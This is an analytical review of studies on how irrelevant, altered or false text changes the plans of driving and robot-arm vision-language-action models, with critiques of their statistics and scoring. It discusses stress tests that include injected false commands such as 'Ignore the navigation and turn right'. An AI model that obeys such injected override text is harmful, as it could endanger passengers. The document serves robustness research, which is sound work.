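With the irrelevant questions, the car also travelled further, completed more of the available time and left the road less often. The differences in distance and off-road rate are about one and a half times their standard errors, so they could easily be due to chance. The difference in completion rate is about three times its standard error, which makes it nearly as hard to attribute to chance as the difference in collisions.

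The longer driving time explains little of the increase in collisions. With the irrelevant questions, the car completed about 1.5 times as many time steps. If the risk per step had stayed the same, one collision would have become one or two.

Little of this shows in the driving score because the penalty for a collision is small relative to the points for speed. In each time step, the car gains points equal to its speed in metres per second, minus 0.1 and any penalties. The penalty for a collision is 200 points. At the target speed of 8 metres per second, the car gains 7.9 points per step, so it makes up for a collision in about 25 steps, or two and a half seconds. If each run with a collision had exactly one, the nine extra collisions lowered the average reward by 90 points. The average fell by only 48, so the car made up nearly half of that loss elsewhere. The score then multiplies the reward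 by the completion rate, which was higher with the irrelevant questions.

The scores also depend on the order of calculation. Suppose a car completes 10% of one run with a reward of 100 and 50% of another with a reward of 900. If we multiply completion by reward for each run and then average, we get (10 + 450) / 2 = 230. If we average first and then multiply, we get 30% × 500 = 150. The first method gives a higher result whenever longer runs also have higher rewards.

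For the irrelevant questions, multiplying the average completion rate by the average reward gives 74.3, which matches the published score. The same calculation for the driving questions gives 56.1, far below the published 93.89. The researchers seem to have multiplied the averages for the irrelevant questions but scored each run separately for the driving questions. If they had multiplied the averages in both conditions, the car would have scored higher with irrelevant questions. In the paper's two main tests of MIMO-VLA, the published scores are about a fifth higher than the products of the averages. A similar increase would raise the score with irrelevant questions to about 90, close to the 93.89 for driving questions.

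The collision result also has a weakness, because 5% is unusually low for this model. In the main tests, with no irrelevant text, MIMO-VLA collided in 11 of 20 runs (55%) when its input covered one time step and in six of 20 (30%) when it covered four. The car with irrelevant questions collided in ten of 20 runs, which is one fewer than the one-step model and not significantly more than the four-step model (p is about 0.33).

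Tang and colleagues do not give the number of time steps used in the noise experiment. The completion rate is 16.68% with driving questions, close to the one-step model's 16.35%, and 25.76% with irrelevant questions, close to the four-step model's 25.02%. These similarities may be a coincidence, but if the two conditions used inputs of different lengths, the comparison mixes the effects of the chat and a longer history.

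Fisher's test accounts for chance differences between runs, but not for differences between versions of the model, such as one round of training producing a better driver than another. The gap between one collision and 11 in tests without irrelevant text suggests that these differences may be large. To find out whether the chat caused the extra collisions, researchers would need to train several copies of the model and test each on the same routes with and without the chat.

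### The car that never moved

With irrelevant sensor text, the car had no collisions and never left the road because it didn't move in any run. The reward of −5.10 fits this, since a stationary car loses 0.1 points per time step and would reach −5.10 after 51 steps. Judged by collisions alone, this was the safest car in the experiment. Similarly, in another of the paper's tests, an older method called Dreamer had a collision rate of 0% but drove an average of two centimetres.

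The model still had the image of the road, which should have been enough to get the car moving, since a version trained on images alone did drive, though poorly. MIMO-VLA had apparently come to rely so heavily on the sensor text that sentences about coffee and puppies could keep the car from moving.

This result is weak evidence about the effect of a chatting passenger, because the condition both added irrelevant sentences and removed the distances and speeds that the model normally used. The car might have stopped even if the researchers had left the sensor text blank. In a real car, software would write the sensor text, and conversation would appear beside it without replacing it. The result is better evidence about a broken sensor feed than about conversation, unless a designer puts transcribed speech in the same field as the measurements.

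Tang and colleagues go further and suggest that accurate sensor text keeps the model robust to chat. To support that, they would have to show that chat does more harm when the sensor text is poor, but they did not test irrelevant questions and irrelevant sensor text together. That test would probably have revealed little, because irrelevant sensor text alone already left the car stationary. The researchers describe their conditions by "noise ratio" but report only 0% and 100%. If they had replaced a quarter or half of the sensor text, the car might still have moved, and chat could then have made a visible difference.

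### Irrelevant text in training or on the road

The paper does not make clear whether the model saw the irrelevant text during training, testing, or both. It introduces the experiment with a driver talking to a passenger, which suggests chat during the drive. But the heading refers to how the quality of text "in training" affects decisions. The irrelevant questions also come with answers, including one that names Prague Castle as the largest castle in the world. A model needs such answers to learn from, but not during a drive, when it writes its own.

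The car's complete failure to move suggests that the sensor text, at least, changed between training and testing. A model trained on sentences about coffee would probably have learned to ignore them and drive from the image, so it should still have been able to drive when tested on more of them. The model may have been trained on accurate text and tested on irrelevant text, or the reverse.

If Tang and colleagues added the irrelevant questions only during the drive, both collision rates could come from the same trained model, and the difference between them would be direct evidence of how chat affects driving. If they added the questions during training, the rates come from two models trained differently. One would have trained on 13,761 frames with no useful questions about the road, and its ten collisions could reflect poor training rather than distraction.

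## Driving tests that keep the scene fixed and change only the text

In Tang and colleagues' experiment, the car that collided ten times may have run a differently trained model from the car that collided once. Testing a single trained model on the same scene with different text avoids this problem. Researchers published several such tests in 2026, mostly on newer models than MIMO-VLA. They used instructions from other drives, sentences placed in the model's own explanation, typing errors and opposite commands, but none added small talk to an instruction. The results suggest that text can shift a driving model's plan even when the model does not follow it.

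### Instructions from other drives

Roy and colleagues ran the test of recent models that comes closest to using unrelated chat. They tested four models on 4,315 of the instructions in doPlan. Each model planned the next five seconds of a scene with no instruction, with the correct instruction, with an instruction from another drive, and with a reversed instruction, such as "change to the left lane" instead of "change to the right lane".

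The table shows the average distance in metres between the planned path and the path the human driver took, measured at ten points half a second apart.

| Instruction given | Alpamayo 2.0 | Alpamayo 1.5 | AutoVLA | OpenEMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.451 | 1.979 | 2.663 | 3.342 |
| Correct | 1.834 | 2.100 | 2.784 | 3.307 |
| From another drive | 1.816 | 2.106 | 2.846 | 3.359 |
| Reversed | 1.858 | 2.081 | 2.872 | 3.340 |

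The correct instruction made three of the four models less accurate. Alpamayo 2.0 was the most accurate model, but its error rose the most, by 38 centimetres, or 26%. An instruction from another drive increased the error slightly less than the correct one did. The presence of an instruction affected this model's accuracy far more than the instruction's content. All three kinds of instruction added at least 36 centimetres to the error, and their effects differed by only 4 centimetres.

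Roy and colleagues published no margins of error for these figures, and their 4,315 instructions are not fully independent, because many describe overlapping stretches of the same drives. The gap of 2 centimetres between the correct instruction and the one from another drive could easily be due to chance, but a rise of 38 centimetres is much less likely to be.

One possible explanation for the small differences between instructions is that the text had too little influence on the plan. To test this, Roy and colleagues changed Alpamayo 2.0's guidance weight, a setting that controls how strongly the navigation text affects the plan. They kept the model's reasoning and its random starting noise fixed, and measured the distance between the plan for the original instruction and the plan for the reversed one:

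S = (1/10) × the sum over ten points of |position with original instruction − position with reversed instruction|.

This separation rose steadily from 0.219 metres at a weight of 1 to 0.679 metres at a weight of 4. At the default weight of 3, it was 0.533 metres, so the content of the instruction changed the plan by about half a metre on average but barely changed the error. This is possible because two plans half a metre apart can be equally far from the human driver's path.

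The same reasoning limits what the error table can show about added text. A plan that ends up 38 centimetres further from the human driver's path has moved at least 38 centimetres, and possibly much more. The published figures do not include the distance between the plans with and without an instruction, so it is unclear whether adding an instruction moves the plan more than reversing the instruction does.

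The guidance weight may also explain why error rose more for Alpamayo 2.0 than for Alpamayo 1.5, which ran at a weight of 1 and had an increase of only 6%. If so, raising the weight to make a car follow instructions more closely would probably also make it more sensitive to any chat that reaches the navigation field.

Stronger guidance did not make Alpamayo 2.0 follow instructions noticeably more often. Roy and colleagues matched 612 instructions, each asking for a single turn, to turns in the recorded drives. Only 4.4% of these turns, or about 27, began within the five seconds that the model plans. For those turns, the plan ended at least a metre towards the requested side 49.3% of the time with the instruction and 48.0% without it. That difference is about one plan, even if the model made three plans for each turn.

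In a second check, the researchers selected 129 instructions for which the human driver had moved at least a metre towards the requested side within five seconds, and generated three plans for each. Across the 387 cases, the model never moved both to the requested side under the original instruction and to the opposite side under the reversed one. Some of the reversed instructions may have been impossible to follow, for example because there was no road on that side, so this result does not measure disobedience alone.

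These results are hard to interpret mainly because the planning period is so short. Of the manoeuvres that Roy and colleagues could match to an instruction, only 9.8% began within five seconds. If the instruction is to turn left after a bridge that is a minute away, a good model should retain it but, apart from preparations such as changing lane, drive as before for the next five seconds. A model may therefore be right to leave its plan unchanged after a correct instruction.

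The experiment is also more relevant to chat than its labels suggest, because many of the correct instructions came too early to act on and were close to irrelevant when the models received them. Alpamayo 2.0 became less accurate when it received text that it mostly should not have acted on yet. However, the text was still a driving request in a field that the model uses for navigation, and a remark unrelated to driving may have less effect there.

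AutoVLA may respond to turn instructions too early. When Roy and colleagues reversed the direction of a turn in the text, AutoVLA's planned heading shifted towards whichever side it named. Even for turns more than a minute away, the shift was about a quarter as large as for turns due within five seconds. This is not necessarily a mistake, because early preparation can be sensible, but a model that shifts its heading left for a turn over a minute away might also do so when a passenger mentions a shop on the left. The other three models showed little consistent response to the named direction.

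### Sentences in the model's own explanation

Some driving models write a short explanation before they plan, which gives text another way to affect the controls. GridDriver is a small model of this kind, built on a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. It can also write the explanation after the plan, as a description. When the explanation comes first, it can influence the plan through attention.

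*GridDriver* (Winter, Engel and colleagues, 2026) replaced the explanation with the researchers' own sentences and measured how the model's three-second plan changed. The scenes came from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. The researchers compared these plans with plans made with no text or with neutral control text of the same length. The table shows the change in the distance the car planned to travel.

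| Text in the explanation slot | Scenes | Change in planned distance |
|---|---|---|
| Generic text, car moving | 2,691 | +0.07 m |
| Generic text, car stopped | 879 | +0.96 m |
| Pedestrian warning, pedestrian present | 578 | −0.46 m |
| Pedestrian warning, no pedestrian | 2,113 | −0.49 m |
| "Road ahead is free", road free | 493 | +0.64 m |
| "Road ahead is free", road blocked | 386 | +0.55 m |

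These figures are for a version of GridDriver whose planner receives the car's speed and other motion data directly. A version without that input showed a similar pattern.

Generic text had almost no effect when the car was moving, but when the car was stopped, it made the model plan to travel almost a metre further. Winter and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate explanations with setting off, because explanations in its training data often followed a cue to proceed. If so, the mere presence of a sentence could make a waiting car more likely to move.

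The published average of 0.96 metres could result from very different behaviour. Every car might plan to creep forward by about a metre, which would be a minor problem in most places. Or one car in ten might plan to drive nearly ten metres while the rest stay where they are, which could be dangerous at a red light.

The content of the text matters too. A pedestrian warning shortened the model's plan by about half a metre whether or not there was a pedestrian. Slowing down for an imaginary pedestrian is usually a fairly safe mistake. It is more worrying that telling the model the road was clear lengthened its plan by 0.55 metres even when something was blocking the road.

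GridDriver's training may explain this trust. Software wrote the training explanations from maps, the car's own motion and the labelled positions of road users. A reviewer checked the explanations for 200 of the nuScenes scenes and found about 90% fully correct. Because the explanations were usually true and sometimes revealed what the car was about to do, training did little to make the model check them against the camera images.

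These results show a risk in letting a model write down what it hears before it plans. If the model summarised a passenger's story about a child running into the road, the summary could affect the plan as if it described the current scene. The results do not show that talk about pedestrians would slow the car, because a passenger's chat would not normally enter the explanation slot.

The same researchers also changed the navigation instruction, where a passenger's words are more likely to appear. Reversing a turn moved the end of the plan 0.65 metres towards the new direction. Asking for a turn where there was no junction moved it only 0.13 metres and did not change the planned distance. An overheard "turn left" on a straight road would be similar. The road layout seems to limit the effect of an impossible instruction but not remove it.

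GridDriver's question-answering test has a format very close to irrelevant conversation. Winter and colleagues put a question directly after the instruction. For example, a request to turn left at a traffic light was followed by a question about the number of nearby cars. The same trained model planned as accurately as a version without question answering. However, Winter and colleagues do not say whether the input included a question when they measured planning, so this result cannot show whether the question disturbed the plan.

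Other models seem to depend less on their written reasoning. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the reasoning of four driving models. They replaced it with full stops, deleted it, reversed the decision in it or inserted a decision from another scene. To measure the effect of a change in meaning, they subtracted the effect of a harmless rewording:

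effect = distance(plan after edit, original plan) − distance(plan after rewording, original plan).

Changing the text's meaning moved the plans only slightly compared with blanking out the cameras. This does not necessarily contradict the GridDriver results, because blanking the cameras is an extreme disturbance and a half-metre shift might look small beside it. The models also differ in design. The planner in one of the four works from an internal summary instead of the written words, while GridDriver's training often placed the explanation directly before the plan.

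Subtracting the effect of a harmless rewording helps test whether a model's stated reasons guide its actions, but it could hide a problem that matters for chat. Suppose reversing the decision moves a plan by 60 centimetres and a harmless rewording moves it by 55. The measured effect is only 5 centimetres, even though the model is very sensitive to its text. Manalu and colleagues' finding of weak dependence on meaning therefore does not establish that irrelevant words would leave the plan unchanged.

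### Typing errors and false commands during a drive

All the tests above were open-loop, so no car carried out the altered plans. Hamid and colleagues ran closed-loop tests in the CARLA simulator with two models, LMDrive and BEVDriver. Each model drove the same routes with different wordings of the instructions, while the map, weather, traffic density and random seed stayed the same. For each kind of change, the researchers used templates to create eight versions of every route's instructions.

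They called one kind of change "noise", but this means typing errors, unusual capitals and altered punctuation. It doesn't include background conversation.

The driving score in this test is

route completion × infraction score,

where route completion is the percentage of the route that the car finishes. The infraction score starts at 1 and shrinks by a set factor each time the car collides or breaks a traffic rule. The table shows the original scores and the change in points for each kind of wording. The short routes are less than 150 metres long and the long routes, which Hamid and colleagues call the full set, are over 500 metres.

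| Instruction | LMDrive, short routes | LMDrive, long routes | BEVDriver, short routes | BEVDriver, long routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (score) | 70.40 | 35.63 | 70.20 | 48.90 |
| Reworded | −14.94 | +5.11 | −8.98 | −5.59 |
| Missing details | −15.18 | −7.10 | −9.76 | −17.65 |
| Typing errors | −14.37 | +9.44 | −0.53 | −6.12 |
| False command | −33.64 | −4.40 | −32.50 | −14.25 |

Typing errors lowered LMDrive's score by 14.37 points on short routes but raised it by 9.44 on long ones. Misspellings contain no useful information that could explain the gain. Hamid and colleagues suggest that a similar gain from reworded instructions occurred because the model fails so often on long routes that a change in wording sometimes happens to produce a better path. If this also explains the gain from typing errors, the higher score is still a sign of instability.

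Results from a second set of typing errors support that interpretation. Hamid and colleagues repeated the experiment with altered instructions written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. On short routes, LMDrive's score fell by 15.19 points, similar to the drop with the first set. On long routes, its score fell by 5.04 points, whereas the first set had raised it by 9.44. The apparent benefit of typing errors therefore depended on the particular errors or on chance.

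It is hard to tell which, because the study reports no repeat runs of the same instruction and no margins of error. *LMDrive* (2023), the paper that introduced the model and the benchmark, gives a rough idea of the normal variation. Over three runs, the best version of the model scored 66.5 ± 3.6 on short routes and 36.2 ± 2.3 on long ones. If the ± values are standard deviations, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of

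√2 × 3.6 ≈ 5.1 points on short routes and √2 × 2.3 ≈ 3.3 on long ones.

LMDrive's changes of 14.37 and 9.44 points are both almost three times as large as this, so normal variation probably doesn't fully explain either of them. But another version of LMDrive varied more on long routes, with a spread of 3.8 points, so a gain of 9.44 would be less remarkable for that version. Changes of four or five points are hard to interpret, and BEVDriver's loss of 0.53 points from typing errors is effectively no change.

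Using the same random seed should reduce this variation, but You and colleagues point out that two runs with the same seed can still differ if parts of the software run at different times.

Hamid and colleagues may also have copied BEVDriver's results for the original instructions from an earlier paper. The scores (48.9 and 70.2) and completion rates (59.7% and 81.3%) are identical to the three-run averages that Winter, Azer and Flohr (2025) published in *BEVDriver*. Hamid and colleagues print all four figures to two decimal places, each ending in zero, and a new set of runs would be very unlikely to reproduce the published figures exactly. If they did copy them, the BEVDriver results compare drives from two different studies and are not a paired test, even though the altered instructions all ran under matched conditions.

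This could also affect a surprising result. On long routes, every change to the instructions improved BEVDriver's infraction score. When details were missing, for example, the score rose from 0.820 to 0.949, while route completion fell from 59.70% to 31.97%. Hamid and colleagues explain that the car left the route early and so had fewer chances to break rules.

A rough calculation suggests that distance explains only part of the improvement. If the car had collected penalties at a steady rate along the route, completing 31.97% of it would give an infraction score of

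0.820^(31.97 / 59.70) ≈ 0.90.

The actual score of 0.949 is higher, possibly because the shorter drives ended before the hardest parts of the routes or because the original figures come from a different set-up. Either way, the higher infraction score does not mean that vague instructions made the car safer. The stationary MIMO-VLA car also avoided collisions without driving well.

Most of the lost points came from unfinished routes. When details were missing, the cars usually left the planned route, while typing errors more often made them stall or run out of time. The benchmark ends a drive when the car strays too far from its route, so a car that makes one wrong turn near the start can lose nearly all the points. A real navigation system would normally calculate a new route, so the score is a poor measure of the inconvenience or danger a passenger would face.

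False commands, such as "Ignore the navigation and turn right", did the most damage on short routes, even though LMDrive was trained to reject some commands. In *LMDrive*, about 5% of the instructions in the benchmark are misleading, such as an order to turn right from a lane that only goes left. The model learned to treat these as finished after about a second. It could recognise these commands by looking at the road, but that does not help when the car could safely carry out the false command.

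*LMDrive* also reports a test in which the model received a short warning when a hazard appeared, alongside its unchanged navigation instruction. In one version of the model, the warnings reduced collisions with vehicles from 0.33 to 0.17 per kilometre and red-light violations from 0.92 to 0.50, so the model can use an added sentence to drive better. During training, the researchers removed the warnings from 75% of the clips, partly to keep the model from becoming too cautious. They did not test extra sentences that had nothing to do with the road.

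Longer instructions alone caused little harm. When the researchers merged some consecutive instructions into groups of two or three, the best version's score on long routes fell from 36.2 to 34.0, which is within its normal variation. However, they merged only a tenth of the instructions, and the result is weak evidence about the effect of several minutes of conversation.

### Opposite instructions from the same starting point

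If irrelevant conversation changes a model's plan only slightly, the model may just be ignoring all text, including its instructions. Language2Drive, by You and colleagues, can reveal this because it tests whether models respond to instructions. Its main part has 64 pairs of opposing instructions in the CARLA driving simulator, with three wordings of each instruction, so every model made 384 drives.

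The six main models completed 118 of their drives as instructed. In 110 of these (93.2%), the same model failed when given the opposite instruction in the same situation. LMDrive had the most successes, 47, but never completed both instructions in a pair. Alpamayo 1.5 and SimLingo each completed two of the 192 pairs.

You et al. see this as evidence that success on one instruction does not demonstrate control by language. That conclusion is sound, but the figure of 93.2% is only slightly higher than chance would produce, because the models rarely succeeded. If each model had succeeded at random, at its own overall rate, about 91% of successes across all six models would have lacked a successful partner. For LMDrive, which completed 12% of its drives, the figure would have been 88%.

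If a situation is easy to drive, a model that understands instructions should often carry out both of them, so paired successes should be more common than expected by chance. They were slightly less common, but the numbers are too small to draw a firm conclusion from the difference.

Clearer evidence comes from models that drive well but do not follow instructions. You et al. also tested eight models in simulations reconstructed from real roads. In 60 drives, Alpamayo 1.5 had no collisions, never left the road, and covered 97% of the reference path on average. It followed only seven of the 60 instructions and completed no pairs. In one situation, it advanced the full length of the reference path whether the instruction was to stay in its lane or move left, but it did not change lanes when instructed to.

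An open-loop test used 441 pairs of instructions for recorded scenes, each with two suitable reference paths that were an average of 3.96 metres apart. Four models' plans for the two instructions were only 0.18 to 0.36 metres apart, less than a tenth of that distance. Alpamayo 2.0's separation of 0.22 to 0.68 metres in the doPlan test is on a similar scale.

The few successes were also sensitive to wording. SimLingo followed 15 of the 128 instructions in at least one of three equivalent wordings, but it failed to follow nine of those 15 in another wording. Each wording had only one run, so some of these failures may be due to chance.

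A model that hardly responds to instructions won't necessarily ignore irrelevant conversation, such as talk about soup. Alpamayo 2.0 showed almost no sign of following directions in the doPlan test, yet its error rose by a quarter when it received an instruction.

### How near these tests come to unrelated chat

A remark about soup is unrelated to driving, leaves the task instruction unchanged and arrives while the car is already moving. The table compares the tests on these three features and includes Tang and colleagues' experiment for reference.

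| Test | Text that changed | Is the text about something other than driving? | Does a task instruction remain intact? | Closed-loop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Questions about castles and beef stew | Yes | The car had no task instruction | Yes |
| Winter and colleagues (GridDriver) | Generic text in the explanation | No particular subject | Yes | No |
| Manalu and colleagues | Full stops in place of the reasoning | No subject at all | Yes | No |
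| *LMDrive* | Added warnings about hazards | No | Yes | Yes |
| Roy and colleagues | Instruction from another drive | No | No, the text replaces it | No |
| Hamid and colleagues | Typing errors | No | No, the errors alter it | Yes |
| You and colleagues | Opposite instruction | No | No, the text replaces it | Yes, in the main test |

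## Robot experiments with removed, replaced and added words

As with Alpamayo 2.0 and driving instructions, text can change what a robot-arm model does even when the model does not follow the text. When researchers delete a robot's instruction, replace it with nonsense or name a different object, the robot often carries out the task it learned for that scene. Yet replacing the instruction with a random sentence can also make the robot fail. There is much less evidence about adding unrelated words to an intact instruction, which is what a chatting bystander would do.

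### Scenes with one task and scenes with ten

Most of these experiments use LIBERO, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. The arm receives camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket". LIBERO has four suites of ten tasks, which differ in how much the scene reveals about the task.

| Suite | What differs between the ten tasks | Can a robot infer the task from the scene? |
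|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Where the objects are | Usually |
| Object | Which objects are there | Usually |
| Goal | Only what the robot should do | No |
| Long | Objects, positions and goals, with several stages per task | Usually |

A robot that ignores its instruction can still succeed if it has learned only one task for the scene. If K tasks are equally common in a scene, and completing one does not complete another, a robot that ignores its instruction can succeed in at most 1/K of trials on average. This limit is 100% for a scene with one task and 10% for the ten tasks of LIBERO-Goal.

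Training on scenes that each have only one task does little to prevent this. If each scene o in the training data always comes with the same instruction, x = f(o), a model that uses only the scene, π(o), can fit every training example as well as a model that also uses the instruction, π(o, x).

A test on the same scenes can't distinguish these two models either, even if it adds talk about soup to the instructions. To find out whether a model responds to instructions, a researcher has to change the instruction and keep the scene the same.

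### Removing the instruction

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten robot models by changing conditions such as camera angle, lighting and the wording of instructions. Rewording the instructions lowered success by 25 percentage points on average, less than any other change except new background textures. To find out why the drop was so small, they gave OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, no instruction at all. Its success on the Object suite barely changed. When they replaced its camera images with black frames, success fell almost to zero.

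Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) repeated the test with five models in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*. The table shows the success rate with the correct instruction, followed by the rate with an empty one. A dash means the comparison has no published figure.

| Model | Object | Spatial | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% → 96% | 92% → 58% | 98% → 12% | – |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93% → 70% | – | 97% → 0% | 83% → 67% |
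| X-VLA | 100% → 60% | 98% → 48% | 94% → 10% | 88% → 28% |
| π0.5 | 91% → 31.6% | 91% → 55% | 92.6% → 5.8% | 86.4% → 56.6% |
| SmolVLA | 89.2% → 0% | – | – | – |

On the Goal suite, no model did much better than the 10% success rate that a robot could achieve without using its instruction. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in six of 50 trials (12%).

This makes one of Fei and colleagues' results hard to explain. They report that removing the instruction from OpenVLA-OFT significantly reduced its performance only on the Long suite, but a model with no instruction should also fail most of the Goal tasks. The two teams may have used different trained versions of the model or supplied the empty instruction differently. Fei and colleagues suggest that long tasks require more guidance from language, but π0.5 retained a larger share of its success on Long than on any other suite.

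Grant and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT 50 times per suite, and π0.5 and SmolVLA 500 times each. For the 500 trials, they ran each of ten tasks 50 times from the same starting arrangement, which is less informative than using 500 different arrangements. π0.5's 31.6% success rate on Object could mean that it nearly always succeeded at three tasks and nearly always failed at the other seven. In a separate batch of 50 trials, its success rate was 22%.

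SmolVLA failed all 500 trials on scenes in which OpenVLA-OFT needed no instruction. In a smaller test, it succeeded in 11 of 12 trials with the correct instruction and in none of 12 with an empty prompt, a single token or a nuisance prompt. The scenes contained enough information to complete the tasks, so the wrong text must have prevented SmolVLA from using it. This may be due more to its training than its design, because a version trained for another benchmark, MetaWorld, succeeded in 82% of easy tasks without an instruction and 85% with one.

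A model that always received an instruction during training may fail with an empty prompt only because the prompt is unfamiliar, so this failure does not prove that the model understands its instructions.

### Replacing the instruction with nonsense or another language

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) replaced words instead of deleting them. They tested two VLAs (π0.5 and GR00T N1.7) and two "world-action models" (FastWAM and LingBot-VA), which also learn how a scene changes over time.

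One condition replaced the names of objects with random nouns, so "pick up the butter and place it in the basket" could become "pick up the volcano and place it in the trophy". Another replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, such as "The purple soup is resting next to the clock", made by filling one of ten templates with random words. Four of the templates are instructions to the robot, such as to move one object towards another, so not all of the sentences resemble idle talk. In both conditions, a trial counted as a success if the robot completed the original task.

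*When Does Language Matter?* (Dong, Han and colleagues, 2026) translated LIBERO's instructions into nine languages with Google Translate. The translations kept the right meaning, but the robot models had mostly learned to act on English. The table combines results for π0.5 from three studies, each of which ran its own comparison with the correct English instruction.

| Text given to π0.5 | Study | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
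|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct instruction | Jiang and colleagues | 98.8% | 98.2% | 98.0% | 92.4% |
| Random nouns | Jiang and colleagues | 99.0% | 96.6% | 81.5% | 94.2% |
| Random sentence | Jiang and colleagues | 66.4% | 64.9% | 11.7% | 78.6% |
| Correct instruction | Dong and colleagues | 97.8% | 98.8% | 97.6% | 93.4% |
| Chinese translation | Dong and colleagues | 67.8% | 69.6% | 16.8% | 72.4% |
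| Correct instruction | Grant and colleagues | 91.0% | 91.0% | 92.6% | 86.4% |
| Empty | Grant and colleagues | 55.0% | 31.6% | 5.8% | 56.6% |

A correct instruction in Chinese helped π0.5 hardly more than a random English sentence, with success rates within about six points of each other on every suite. The studies used separately run models, so small differences mean little, but success consistently collapsed on the Goal suite and fell much less where the robot could infer the task from the scene.

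The choice of suite can greatly change the apparent result. With Spanish instructions, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97.8% of Object trials, almost the same as its 98.4% in English, but in only 11.2% of Goal trials. Testing only on Object could therefore give the misleading impression that the model understands Spanish.

The Object results are better evidence about the effect of irrelevant conversation than the Goal results. Success on Goal inevitably collapses with a random sentence, because the sentence doesn't tell the robot what to do. On Object, OpenVLA-OFT's 96% success without any instruction shows that the scenes contain enough information for the task. If π0.5 had ignored the random sentence and relied on the scene as successfully, it would not have lost 33 points, so at least some of that loss probably came from the unfamiliar text disturbing the model. The other three models' success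 on Object with random sentences ranged from 49.2% to 87.0%, so the size of the effect varies widely.

The random nouns appear almost harmless on Object, but this result is weakened by a gap in how words were chosen for replacement. Jiang and colleagues searched LIBERO's instructions for 45 words, including "butter" and "basket" but not "soup", "ketchup", "milk", "juice" or "dressing". In five of the ten Object tasks, they seem to have replaced the word "basket" but left the name of the object to pick up. The instruction about ketchup, for instance, would still have contained the word "ketchup".

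Jiang et al. also used RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, and ran each task 100 times. With random sentences, success fell from 72.8% to 48.9% for π0.5 and from 92.9% to 59.6% for LingBot-VA. Each condition had 5,000 trials, so chance can't explain drops this large. They don't state the number of trials for LIBERO.

### Asking for a different object

Changing the instruction to name another object in the same scene tests whether a robot follows language at all. When Fei and colleagues did this on the Object suite, success fell almost to zero. In one trial, they asked for the butter and the robot picked up the alphabet soup, the target in the original task.

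Jiang and colleagues measured how often this happens. In the simulated scenes, every object was visible, within reach and part of the training data. In the table, "went for" means the arm made a committed approach to an object or tried to handle it.

| Setting and model | Went for the requested object | Completed the requested task | Went for the original object | Completed the original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
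| Simulation, π0.5 | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| Simulation, GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Simulation, FastWAM | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| Simulation, LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| Real robot, π0.5 | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| Real robot, GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

The percentages for the real robots are consistent with 120 trials per model, which would be four for each of the 30 changed instructions (six scenes with five alternative objects each). If that count is right, GR00T went for the requested object in five trials and the original one in 113.

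These models had nearly perfect scores with the original instructions. They pick up objects reliably, but the instruction has little influence on which object they choose.

Other results are less one-sided. In Grant and colleagues' tests, naming the wrong object reduced the older GR00T N1.5's success at the original Object task from 93% to 50%. They also trained π0.5 on seven tabletop tasks with a real arm. In 49 ordinary trials, the instruction asked either for stacked blocks or for a soft toy in a bowl, and the arm's movements never matched the wrong one of these two tasks. The objects may have been in different positions for each task, in which case the arm could still have used the scene to choose.

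### How words reach the action without controlling it

Jiang and colleagues examined the models' internals and ruled out one possible explanation for why a robot goes for the wrong object, which is that its model discards the new words early on.

They began with a method they call an action lens. π0.5 starts with random noise and refines it into a series of movements in ten steps, each using 18 layers. Normally, only the last layer's result goes to the output stage. The researchers also applied the output stage to the earlier layers' results, which gave them a rough reading of the action after each layer.

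For each model, they took one successful run of an Object task and stopped at every moment when the model planned new movements. They repeated the planning with different text but the same images, arm position and starting noise. The robot did not carry out the new plans. For each layer and step, they calculated

D = the average of (action value with changed text − action value with original text)².

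The values describe the gripper's planned movement, rotation, and opening or closing. D was generally smallest when the new text named an object that was not in the scene, larger when it named another visible object, and largest when it was a random sentence. The differences generally grew in the later refinement steps.

The words therefore affected the planned movement, but D measures only the size of a change, not whether the arm would have moved closer to the requested object. A random sentence changes far more words than a new noun does, which may be enough to explain its larger effect. With only one run per model, the ranking may not hold for other tasks.

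Next, the researchers tested whether the models retained the name of the requested object. They trained probes, simple formulas that predict something from a model's internal values. Using the values at the positions of the instruction's words, the probes identified the requested object almost perfectly. But in each scene, only the object's name changed in the instruction, so the result mainly shows that the models retained the name, not that they had connected the word "milk" with the milk in the image.

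The researchers also estimated how much the instruction contributed to the action through attention. They multiplied each token's value by its attention weight, passed the result through the attention head's output matrix, and summed over all heads and layers. A token's share was the size of its total divided by the sum of these sizes for all tokens. For π0.5, the instruction's share was 26% to 28% on LIBERO, 10% in the real scenes and about 2% on RoboTwin. Most of the rest came from the images and the robot's position.

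Jiang et al. see these low attention shares as part of the reason language fails to control the action. However, the shares do not predict how much damage a random sentence does, and irrelevant text can do harm even when the share is low. The shares are nearly the same for all four LIBERO suites, yet the random sentence lowered π0.5's success rate by 14 to 86 points. On RoboTwin, the instruction had a share of only 2%, but a random sentence still reduced successes by a third.

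In one example, the researchers changed the requested object from tomato sauce to barbecue sauce. The model's attention from the new word to the image stayed on the tomato sauce, and the robot picked that up. They also compared π0.5 before and after its training on LIBERO. Before training, the model's internal values for instructions were grouped by the object named. Afterwards, the values in the middle layers were grouped by scene. One would expect this if training on scenes that each had one task taught the model to rely on the scene, but the comparison does not prove that the regrouping caused the wrong choices.

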